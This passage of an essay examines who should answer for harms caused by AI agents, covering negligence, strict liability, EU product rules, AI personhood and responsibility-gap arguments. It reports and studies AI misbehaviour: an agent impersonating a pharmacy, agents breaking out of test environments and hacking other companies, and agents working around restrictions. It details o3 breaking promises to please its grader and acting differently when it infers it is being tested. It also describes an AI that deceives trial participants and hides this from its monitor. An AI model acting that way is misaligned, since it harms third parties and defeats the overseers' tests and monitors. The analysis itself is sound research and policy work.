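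AB 316 would not change that outcome. The developer's lawyer could not plead that the agent acted on its own, but she could call an engineer to testify that no agent had ever done such a thing. Much of the evidence would be the same under either plea.

This defence gets harder to use as people learn more about how agents behave. After Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping, another developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an agent working around a full calendar. It could still argue that impersonation was a different kind of harm, and a court would have to decide how broadly to describe the earlier agents' behaviour. The pharmacy's best evidence would include reports about what AI systems tend to do, the kind of report that critics of the agency framing distrust.

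Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, has traditionally applied to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, even if he bought the strongest cage available. The tiger's independence doesn't excuse him, and is one of the reasons for the rule. If developers were strictly liable for their agents, the pharmacy would have to show only that the agent caused its loss, whether or not the tests had found anything.

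The main argument for such a rule is that nobody yet knows which precautions are enough. In a commentary on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, the Institute for Law & AI objected that developers would have been liable only if they failed to take the precautions listed in the bill. It argued that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, and that developers will keep working on it if they bear the risk of harm.

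Suppose one developer's agents cause a hundred losses like the pharmacy's each year, $4 million in all, and a $1 million research project would halve them. If the developer has to pay for every loss, the project saves it $2 million a year and is clearly worth the money. If it has to pay only when it has been careless, and no other company does such research, a court might well decide that skipping the project wasn't careless. The developer would then save $1 million by not doing the research.

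The case against strict liability is that a developer would pay for harms it had no way of preventing. It might raise its prices or withhold a useful product, and a small company might not find an insurer. The florist would also have less reason to watch what her agent did if the developer always paid. (A later section takes up catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.)

Strict liability can also leave victims without an explanation. Because fault is irrelevant, the developer could compensate the pharmacy before anyone asked what the developer's managers knew. The public would learn more from a negligence trial at which those managers had to testify.

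A legislature can combine these rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which organised the 2023 pause letter, has written a model bill that adds strict liability for developers and leaves negligence law in place. It exempts deployers and users, and voids contracts that make other parties cover a developer's losses. But a developer that releases its model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for others to download would be strictly liable for later catastrophes only if those catastrophes were "reasonably foreseeable".

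Courts could also treat the florist like an employer. If a human assistant had impersonated the pharmacy to get her a van, she would probably have had to pay, as employers usually do, even if she had chosen him carefully. To extend this rule to AI agents, courts would need a way to decide whether an agent had done wrong. They could ask whether a person who did the same things would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and compares it to calling a king's act unlawful even though nobody can prosecute him. The essay favors giving agents real legal duties, mainly because they may think and act too differently from people for the comparison to work. Under either approach, a court could call the agent a wrongdoer and still make a person or company pay for the harm.

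### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament considered making robots themselves liable. In a resolution on robotics, it asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating victims, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused.

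More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had relied too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights, including a right to be paid. If they had the status of companies, people would still have to represent and direct them, as with any company. One of the signatories, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

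The European Parliament did not pursue the idea of giving AI systems legal personality. Its October 2020 resolution on AI liability stated that AI systems have no legal personality and concentrated on the people who operate them.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached certain duties of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links renewed calls for new rules since then to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which did harm during testing,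 before any commercial release.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were negligent. It also states that software is a product, which lawyers had disagreed about under the previous directive of 1985. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. An AI agent that impersonates strangers would probably fail this test, even if its developer had worked carefully.

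Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. An explanatory passage adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold, if the defect came from a later software update or from the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied.

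Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles unforeseeability. They can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was on sale or under their control. This is harder to prove than ordinary care because it depends on what anyone knew, not just the manufacturer. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions.

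As of early December 2026, member states had until December 9 to write these rules into national law. The rules cover only products that companies put on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs older products.

Only individuals can claim under the new directive, for injury or for damage to private property and data. The pharmacy could not recover the value of its insulin, but a patient who fell ill for lack of it might have a claim. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, which could exclude a model that breaks out during a test. Hugging Face, as a company harmed by such a model, would have faced both obstacles.

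### An AI that nobody owns

So far, people harmed by AI have always had somebody to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, neither negligence nor strict liability helps the victim find a defendant. An owner might also hide behind anonymous shell companies, or the system might consist of free software that hundreds of strangers wrote.

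Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose giving some AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI system could own money and be a defendant without having a vote. They set aside whether the system is conscious and ask only whether the arrangement would be useful.

Their main precedent comes from maritime law. Because a ship's owner may be abroad or impossible to identify, a court can arrest the ship itself and, if nobody comes forward to pay the claim, sell it to compensate the victim. A court could similarly seize an AI system's funds or order the system shut down. For a system that truly has no owner, this is better than leaving the victim with no one to sue.

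Leibo and colleagues also consider a simpler solution, in which the law requires every AI system to have a named person or company responsible for it. They reject it because owners can die or conceal themselves. But an owner who hides behind shell companies is unlikely to register an AI system as a legal person either. They suggest enforcing registration through the companies that provide the underlying language models, which could refuse service to agents without valid credentials. Those companies could just as well refuse service to agents without a named owner and insurance.

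Legal personhood is harder to justify for an AI system whose owner is known. Leibo and colleagues argue that such an owner might avoid liability by saying he did not control or foresee what his AI did. AB 316 and strict liability address this problem more directly than personhood does, because they keep the claim against the owner.

They also describe a fund that Roman slave owners could set up so that a slave could do business for them. If the business failed, the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. They suggest that the law could similarly require AI agents to carry registered capital or insurance. In the florist's case, suppose the agent is a legal person with $10,000 in its account, and its owner's liability is limited to that amount. The pharmacy would recover a quarter of its loss, and the owner would keep whatever the agent had already earned for him.

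This is what critics mean when they say that personhood would shield owners. The law already lets companies protect their shareholders in the same way, but a company's directors are people a court can question and sometimes punish. An AI system can also be copied, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under sanctions might clone itself under a new name, as some business owners close an indebted company and open another. They also assume that the law already holds the companies behind the underlying models accountable, although much of the dispute is about whether it does.

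A mandatory fund would be useful without the limit. If the law required every agent to carry insurance but let victims claim whatever the insurance didn't cover from the agent's owner or developer, the pharmacy could recover the full $40,000 as long as one of them could pay.

### Liability for unintended actions

Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills to hold companies liable for AI harms, none of which is law. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, according to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, reported in October 2026, would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's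 CLAIM Act, reported a few days later, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with misalignment. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline in November 2026 and a draft on December 2. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Government evaluators would also work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a dangerous model. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

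In this draft, the agency framing helps define the company's duty, which is to pay when its model takes an action the company did not intend. Jacobs also describes models as the actors when she argues for regulating their developers. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she complains that AI developers are left to regulate themselves even as their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

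How much the draft would help the pharmacy depends on whether a victim must also prove that the developer was careless. If so, a developer that had tested thoroughly might still avoid paying. If not, the pharmacy could recover its $40,000 even if the developer had been careful, and the developer could not plausibly defend itself by saying it had intended its agent to impersonate a pharmacy.

The developer's lawyers would then have a reason to argue that someone else had intended the act. If the florist had told her agent to get a van "whatever it takes", they could say the agent had only followed her orders. The court would have to decide whether she had asked for a fraud by typing those words in a hurry.

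## Can a machine be an agent without taking responsibility from people?

The lawyers for the florist and the pharmacy could both call the florist's program an agent and still disagree about who should pay. Besides its legal meaning, the word has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, an agent is anything that pursues a goal with little direct control from people. The program was an agent in this sense because it kept trying until it had a van, and nobody told it to impersonate a pharmacy. In the thick sense, an agent also understands what it is doing and can answer for it, so it is fair to blame it for doing wrong.

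If a machine can be an agent in the thin sense alone, calling it an agent need not take blame away from anyone. Some critics reply that thin agency isn't really agency. Some philosophers worry instead that when a machine can't be blamed, there may also be no person who controls it well enough to be blamed for what it does.

### Agents without minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained thin agency by describing how people predict behaviour. A woman playing chess against a computer can't work through its code, but she can predict that it will protect its queen by assuming it is trying to win, since losing the queen would hurt its chances. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He thought, roughly, that if people can reliably predict what something will do by supposing that it has beliefs and goals, there is no deeper question about whether it really has them. The chess player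 can take this stance without resenting the computer when it beats her.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that something without a mind can be a moral agent. They proposed that an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a machine passes these tests depends on how much detail the observer considers. A drug pump that learns a patient's daily routine seems to him to be changing its own rules, but an engineer who can read the program sees it following one fixed rule for updating some numbers.

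Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if everything it does stays within a set limit, and evil if anything it does crosses that limit. A pump that must never give more than 10 milligrams an hour would be evil if it once gave 12, though most people would call it unsafe rather than evil. But Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, so "evil" means that somebody needs to prevent the action, and leaves open who must answer for it. A later paper, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), objected that they had not explored deeply enough whether an agent that rewrites its own program could free its designer of responsibility.

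*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) also describes steps between thin and thick agency. The simplest agent is a robot that collects objects of a certain shape from around a room and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent pursues its goal within rules, as a footballer does. Another does so while supervised by someone who can stop it or take over, like a self-driving car with an attentive driver. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its actions and either defend itself or change its ways, and only this kind is a fitting target of blame.

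### The comparison with negligent hiring

Some researchers in AI ethics use the word "agent" because they want people to take more responsibility. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, chose it to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, which they found in Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's work. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with four marks:

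- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world without a person stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or looks far ahead.

A student who reviews the research on a topic with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the summary. A program that does all this when given only the topic has more agency than the search engine, and the student has less say over which papers are used. Chan and colleagues don't consider a typical factory robot an agent, even if it runs for weeks without an operator, because it affects only the product it is making.

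They insist that recognising a system's agency "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They share the critics' worries about hidden labour and hidden decisions but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who think a machine can't have agency won't notice when they are handing over their own agency to one.

Chan and colleagues cite the law on negligent hiring, which can hold employers liable, to show that one party can be responsible for another's acts. Suppose a removal firm hires a man without checking his references, and he steals a customer's jewellery. He is to blame for the theft, but the firm is also to blame for sending him into her house. His decision to steal doesn't excuse the firm, because the possibility of theft was the reason to check.

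An agent can cause harm without taking responsibility from the people who put it to work. If a removal firm hires a man without checking his references and he steals from a customer, the firm is at fault even though he is the thief. Similarly, the firm is at fault if it uses an AI agent it never tested and the agent charges her twice to meet a sales target. If the firm had checked the man's references thoroughly and found nothing, the customer could still blame him. But nobody can sensibly blame an AI system, so if both the firm and the developer had tested the agent carefully, on this comparison she has nobody to blame.

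The same difference is a reason to expect more of companies that use AI. An employer relies partly on its workers' consciences and on their fear of prison. A company can't count on either in an AI agent, so it has to make up for them with testing, supervision and limits on what the agent can access. The developer is also more closely connected to the agent than an employer is to a worker, because it trained the tendencies that led to the harm.

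### Is agency something a program can have?

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the idea of measuring how much agency a program has, quoting the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They argue that agency is a status people give one another, and that it makes no sense apart from accountability.

Their own account, which they take from anthropology, has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it has rights and duties to act in certain ways. They compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control of behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of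 accountability, which was the expectation that an agent would return favours.

A driving licence shows why this view is attractive. A teenager might drive perfectly in a private field, but testing her reflexes can't show whether she is allowed to drive on the road, because that depends on what other people have decided. Timaite and Castelle think societies should license AI agents in a similar way, and note that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars. A licence is also useful because it settles, before any accident, who must answer for the car.

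They also suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame an agent for failing, accept its explanation, or give it a present and expect one in return. They expect some of these questions to sound absurd. A chatbot can explain its conduct, but its explanation may have little to do with what produced its earlier answer. A clerk who invents a new reason each time somebody complains hasn't answered for his conduct either. For the same reason, a chatbot's fluent apology doesn't make it a responsible agent in Nyholm's sense.

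If agency includes accountability, then a company that says "our agent did it" is claiming that its product can be held accountable, a status nobody has granted it. Timaite and Castelle think companies have an incentive to make this claim because it could shift blame from them to an opaque program. The experiments on blame only weakly supported that fear, but such a shift would be a serious problem if it happened.

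Their theory is weaker as a criticism of Chan and colleagues. OpenAI's agents would have attacked Hugging Face no matter what anyone called them. Before giving a program access to its servers, a company needs to know how far the program can pursue a goal without instructions. Engineers can test that without deciding what status the program has in society. Chan and colleagues use "agency" for this ability, while Timaite and Castelle use it for a place in a system of praise, blame and duty. Much of their disagreement would disappear if they used different words for the two.

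Timaite and Castelle also accept that language models are already agents for researchers who study whether models deceive people, because those researchers treat the models as accountable. The same reasoning has an awkward consequence, since a company and its customers could make a chatbot an agent just by agreeing to hold it accountable. To rule that out, the theory needs a limit on who may grant agency, and Timaite and Castelle look to regulators to set it.

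### Moral significance without moral agency

Deborah Johnson's objection is different, because it doesn't depend on what people attribute to a machine. According to Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), the standard philosophical account of action has five conditions:

1. The agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. It does something outwardly.
3. Its inner state causes what it does.
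4. What it does has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Computers can meet all of these conditions except the one about beliefs, desires and intentions. Johnson emphasizes intention most, and she thinks it comes from an agent's freedom. For example, John and Jack may have the same beliefs about Mary and the same wish to stop her, but only John forms the intention to shoot. Some people reply that programs that learn are also unpredictable, so they might be free too. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom. Our ignorance is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

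Johnson's account of what computers are instead is more persuasive. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war has ended. Nobody meant to kill that child, but the explosion differs from a lightning strike because a designer made the mine to go off under a certain weight and soldiers buried it in that field. Johnson calls such things moral entities. They aren't to blame for what they do, but how people have made them matters morally, so she wants moral criticism to cover the designer, the user and the thing itself.

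She complained that the debate forced people to call computers either moral agents or morally irrelevant, and public argument still tends to offer two choices. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". It argues that AI is a tool, because agency requires forethought, intention and the ability to reflect on oneself. Someone who accepts this definition still has to ask what AI will do when nobody is operating it, since some tools, such as landmines, act without an operator.

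### Who caused the 2003 blackout?

Many critics of the agency framing come from science and technology studies, but some of the field's best-known work describes things as agents. For Bruno Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. A door closer qualifies, because without it somebody would have to shut the door. On this view an AI system is an actor in the same sense as a door closer, so its agency is hardly a reason to excuse anyone. But the sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that ascribing agency to things could still deflect attention from people's power and accountability.

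Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, agrees with Latour that people seldom act without things, but she asks who draws the line between person and machine. Suppose an army reports that a drone chose its target. An analyst compiled the list of permitted targets, and a commander set how certain the drone had to be before it fired. By drawing the line around the drone alone, the army leaves both people out of its account. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman argues that precisely because people's actions are increasingly inseparable from their technologies, there is "an urgent need to reinstate human deliberation" in matters of life and death.

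In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), the political theorist Jane Bennett applies Latour's approach to the blackout of August 14, 2003, which spread from the American Midwest and left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. She attributes it to a loose grouping of people and things that included power plants, overheated wires, a brush fire, energy traders, legislators and the electricity itself.

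Part of Bennett's explanation concerns reactive power, which maintains the voltage a power grid needs. It fades over long distances, and power plants that produce more of it have less ordinary power to sell. A 1992 law encouraged companies to trade electricity across the continent. The added trade loaded the transmission lines, which used up more reactive power, but the plants had no financial reason to supply it. When lines along Lake Erie failed, the current reversed and looped through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Bennett writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot".

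FirstEnergy, the Ohio company whose plant was among the first to fail, had made a similar point in its own defence. Its spokesman said that any analysis must take account of large unplanned flows of power. Bennett sees the danger in this argument and remarks that the company's directors were "all too eager" to conclude that nobody was really to blame. But she also finds it hard to hold them responsible in the strongest sense, because she thinks individuals cannot bear full responsibility for their effects.

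Cubitt (2010) reads Bennett as arguing that FirstEnergy was not responsible. That goes too far, since she denies only that anyone is fully responsible. She also says that her approach widens the search for the sources of a harm, and the sources she lists include selfish intentions and energy policy. She ends by asking whether people should acknowledge the agency of things to resist a politics of blame, or play it down to hold particular people to account. According to the blog post *vibrant food energy matters* (2010), she hints that she prefers to acknowledge it.

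The official inquiry was less hesitant to blame FirstEnergy. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, it found that the company had violated four voluntary reliability standards. Employees didn't know that their line-monitoring software had stopped working, and the company had failed to trim trees, which then short-circuited three of its high-capacity lines.

Bennett's chronology lists these short circuits as "wire-tree encounters", as though the wire and the tree had met by chance. The phrase is accurate, but it leaves out FirstEnergy's duty to trim the trees. Her attention to electricity hid no one, and it led her to the law of 1992 and the people who passed it, whom a reader interested only in FirstEnergy might have missed. An account can therefore treat things as actors without hiding the people responsible, as long as it also identifies which actors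 had duties.

### The responsibility gap argument

The argument for a responsibility gap concerns harms that happen even though everybody kept the rules, unlike the FirstEnergy case, in which the company broke rules it could have kept. Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he held that the less people can directly control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons, imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender.

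The two versions differ in detail, but together they amount to this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have predicted it.
2. The programmers of a machine that learns can't fully control or predict what it will do.
3. The officer who sends it out can't either, because his orders don't determine which target it attacks.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because it can't suffer from any punishment.
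5. There is nobody else to blame.
6. Nevertheless, the killings call for someone to blame.

If all six are true, there is a responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that because someone must be responsible for deaths in war, it would be wrong to use these weapons at all. Arms manufacturers would not welcome that conclusion, though critics of the agency framing often suspect that talk of such gaps helps manufacturers. Similarly, if a company tells a regulator that nobody can be responsible for what its product does, the regulator can reasonably answer that the company shouldn't sell it.

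Some writers have proposed addressing the gap with compensation. As Nyholm recounts, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin noted that the owner of a self-driving car that kills someone may have acted like every other owner and merely had worse luck. They proposed that all users share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. John Danaher pointed out that people also want to see someone punished, and he called the lack of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap". Insurance wouldn't satisfy that wish, and people looking for a culprit could then blame whoever was nearest, as they did with Rafaela Vasquez.

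### Shared agency

In his main reply, Nyholm denies the claims in premises 2 and 3 that people lack enough control over the machine. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents, but he doesn't think they act alone, because people start, supervise and manage them. He therefore compares the machine to a junior member of a team, whose superiors are responsible for what the team does.

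He discusses two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and the company wrote, "We clearly bear some responsibility". In May, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies then promised to improve their systems. Tesla could change how all its cars detected trucks, something the man could not do, so it is hard to accept that he alone was in control.

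Nyholm was writing about most of the automated systems that existed in 2017, and his picture of a supervised team fits some newer systems less well. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without a person watching each one. The company had started the tests and could stop them, so it was still in charge in Nyholm's sense, but it didn't know what most of the agents were doing. In a case like this, the company had a duty to others to supervise its agents, and saying so is a different reply to the argument from Nyholm's.

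### Duties that come with deployment

That reply rejects premise 1, or at least the assumption that a person must be able to predict the particular harm. Nyholm gives the example of someone who uses dangerous equipment that works at random. She is responsible for the harm it causes because she knew when she switched it on that she couldn't predict or control what it would do. Johnson makes the same point about a program that searches for vulnerable computers and learns better ways of infecting them. After a while, its designer and its user may not know exactly how it works, but in her view this doesn't excuse them, because it means only that they are "engaging in risky behavior".

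A developer can also shape what an agent tends to do without predicting any single action. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report partly funded by OpenAI, examines how willing an AI agent should be to take risks. It compares a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Each is worth 4.5 on average, so a system that judges bets only by their average would accept either, while nearly everyone would see them as very different bets.

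Suppose such a system loses its user's savings on the larger bet. The developer may never have imagined that bet, but it decided how the system would treat risk. If the developer had let the system copy a reckless user's attitude to risk, the user would plausibly bear more of the blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless AI agents could create responsibility gaps, but in both versions of this case somebody chose the recklessness.

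Nyholm thinks that unpredictability could produce a gap only if it came from real agency in the machine. But it isn't obvious why even real agency should excuse anyone. When a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs his brother, we don't usually blame the shopkeeper, partly because the buyer made his own decision and can answer for it. A machine with only thin agency can't answer for anything, so its "decision" gives us no one to blame in place of the people who deployed it, and no reason to treat them more gently than the user of the random equipment.

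The duty to be careful doesn't cover every case, because some risks are worth taking. Suppose a hospital's old system led to 20 serious dosing errors a year, and a well-tested program reduces the number to 10. One of those 10 errors injures a child in a way nobody had reason to expect, and the child would have been safe under the old system. It would be unfair to blame the hospital for adopting the program, since keeping the old system would have injured more children.

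Even then, the gap is only in responsibility. The hospital can still be accountable to the parents and liable for the costs of the child's care. Matthias and Sparrow's argument is about who deserves blame, so accepting all six premises would not excuse a company from opening its records.

### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of things, including machines. This challenges premise 4 and the idea in premise 1 that the conditions for blame are fixed. People already criticise a chatbot's answers, ask it for reasons and correct it, much as they do with a child long before she is fully responsible for her actions.

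But correcting a child is partly meant to help her become someone who can answer for herself, and correcting a machine may not do this. Tigard's solution also comes closest to what critics of the agency framing fear. If people could satisfy their wish for a culprit by criticising the machine, they might stop asking about the company, just as some reporters treated Grok's apology as though it had come from xAI.

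One can also reject premise 6. Many terrible accidents call for sympathy and help but not blame. If a carefully maintained boiler explodes because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, few people would say the explosion left a gap in responsibility. On this view, an unforeseeable harm from a carefully tested AI system is the same kind of accident.

That is probably right about the hospital's program, but it is harder to accept about the florist's agent. The pharmacy's owner can read the email that cancelled her van. It is polite, gives her business's name, and is entirely false. A boiler can't produce anything that looks so much like a deliberate wrong, so she will want to know who lied. If the developer tested its agent carefully, it may be that nobody lied. She could still fairly demand that the developer find out why its agent wrote the email and tell her.

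## When do the two framings compete, and when do they not?

The usual reply to critics of the agency framing is that "Why did the system do this?" and "Who must answer for it?" are different questions, so asking the first need not get in the way of the second. For example, the pharmacy's owner wants the developer to explain the false email so she can tell whether the agent will do the same thing next week. She also wants her $40,000, since an explanation wouldn't pay for the insulin.

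The reply is easier to test with four questions than with two. Suppose the florist got her agent through an online booking service. The service licensed the agent from its developer and runs a filter meant to stop emails written in someone else's name.

| Question | Framing that answers it | Answer in the florist's case |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the behaviour? | Agency | Training rewarded completed bookings, so the agent impersonates people when it runs out of honest options |
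| What would have prevented the harm? | Both | Different training, or a better filter |
| Who had the duty and the power to prevent it? | Accountability | The developer for the training, the booking service for the filter |
| Who must repair it? | Accountability | Whoever the law requires to pay the pharmacy |

The last two questions can have different answers. Australian ministers had the power to stop Robodebt, for instance, but taxpayers paid for the settlement. The answers can also depend on each other, since a court can't decide what the developer should have foreseen without asking what produced the behaviour.

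### One harm with two causes

Suppose the agent writes an email in somebody else's name on 1 errand in 100, and the filter is down a tenth of the time. If the two failures are independent, then over 100,000 errands the agent writes 1,000 such emails, the filter stops 900, and 100 reach their targets, so 1 errand in 1,000 ends in harm.

Retraining the agent so that it never impersonated anyone would prevent all 100 harms, and so would a filter that never broke down. Each repair accounts for 100% of the harm, so the two percentages add up to 200. Causes that have to occur together do not divide a fixed total between them, so learning more about the agent's part is no reason to think the booking service's part was smaller. Experiments that make participants divide 100 points of blame do not let them give this answer, because more points for one cause leave fewer for the other.

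The effects of partial repairs don't simply add up either. Halving the number of false emails leaves 50 harms, and halving the filter outages as well leaves 25. Halving the outages therefore prevents 25 harms if it is done second, but 50 if it is done first. A court that has to divide the damages between the companies will need another basis for doing so, such as how careless each company was.

The two failures may not be independent. The agent starts impersonating people on busy Saturdays, when all the vans are taken, and the same rush may overload the filter. If half the false emails go out while the filter is down, 500 reach their targets instead of 100. The same thing could happen if the agent had learned to wait for an outage. More computing power for the filter might fix the overload, but an agent that looks for gaps would probably find another. The booking service can't choose the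 right repair until somebody finds out why the false emails and the outages coincide.

These figures also don't settle who should have acted. A reliable filter might cost $10,000 and retraining the agent $5 million. If only one booking service uses the agent, the filter is much cheaper. If a thousand services use it, their filters would cost $10 million in total, and it makes more sense to expect the developer to retrain the agent. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least cost avoider. Promises can also create duties, so a service that had promised its customers a working filter should have provided one whatever the developer did.

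### A tendency that nobody chose

An inquiry that looked only at people's decisions could miss a tendency in the model that nobody chose. During training, a program called a grader scores the model's answers, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

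*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by giving copies of the same model opposite false beliefs about them. The researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task and made it promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

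They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both taken from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In one run, the late version recalled that leadership considered any broken commitment a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the usual tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, produced a similar pattern.

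Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, using trivial coding-style habits, such as single or double quotation marks, and conflicts between other authorities. The model increasingly sided with the grader during training when the documents described a conflict between the grader and somebody else, but its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Better absorption is therefore unlikely to explain the shift towards the grader. But the evidence that this shift grew with training comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the trend was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

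Somebody at OpenAI approved the graders, and somebody decided how long to train. Both could have done so without wanting a model that breaks promises to get a better score from its grader. Investigators could identify both people, find that each had made a normal decision, and never learn what the decisions had produced together.

A rule that managers must test their models could also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a regulator requires an honesty test before release, and the model infers that the test rewards honesty. The model might break its promise in only 9% of runs, and the manager in charge could truthfully report a good result. In a customer's office, where finishing the job seems to matter most, the model might break its promise in closer to 87% of runs. The rule is much less useful if nobody knows how models respond to tests. Developers that rely on an ordinary honesty test now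 have a published reason to doubt the result.

### Harms too large to pay for

The question of who must repair a harm sometimes has no useful answer. The Future of Life Institute defends its model bill on strict liability by pointing to failures so large that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb the losses. But a developer couldn't absorb them either, so the threat of having to pay does less to deter developers from risking the most dangerous failures.

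A developer worth $50 billion might build a system with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $2 billion, so society would gain from a $500 million precaution that removed the risk. But the developer could lose at most the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss would be only $100 million. If its managers cared only about money, they would not buy the precaution. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone or destroyed the courts.

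In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay beforehand, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from another AI system meant to monitor it. The drug then injures 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total.

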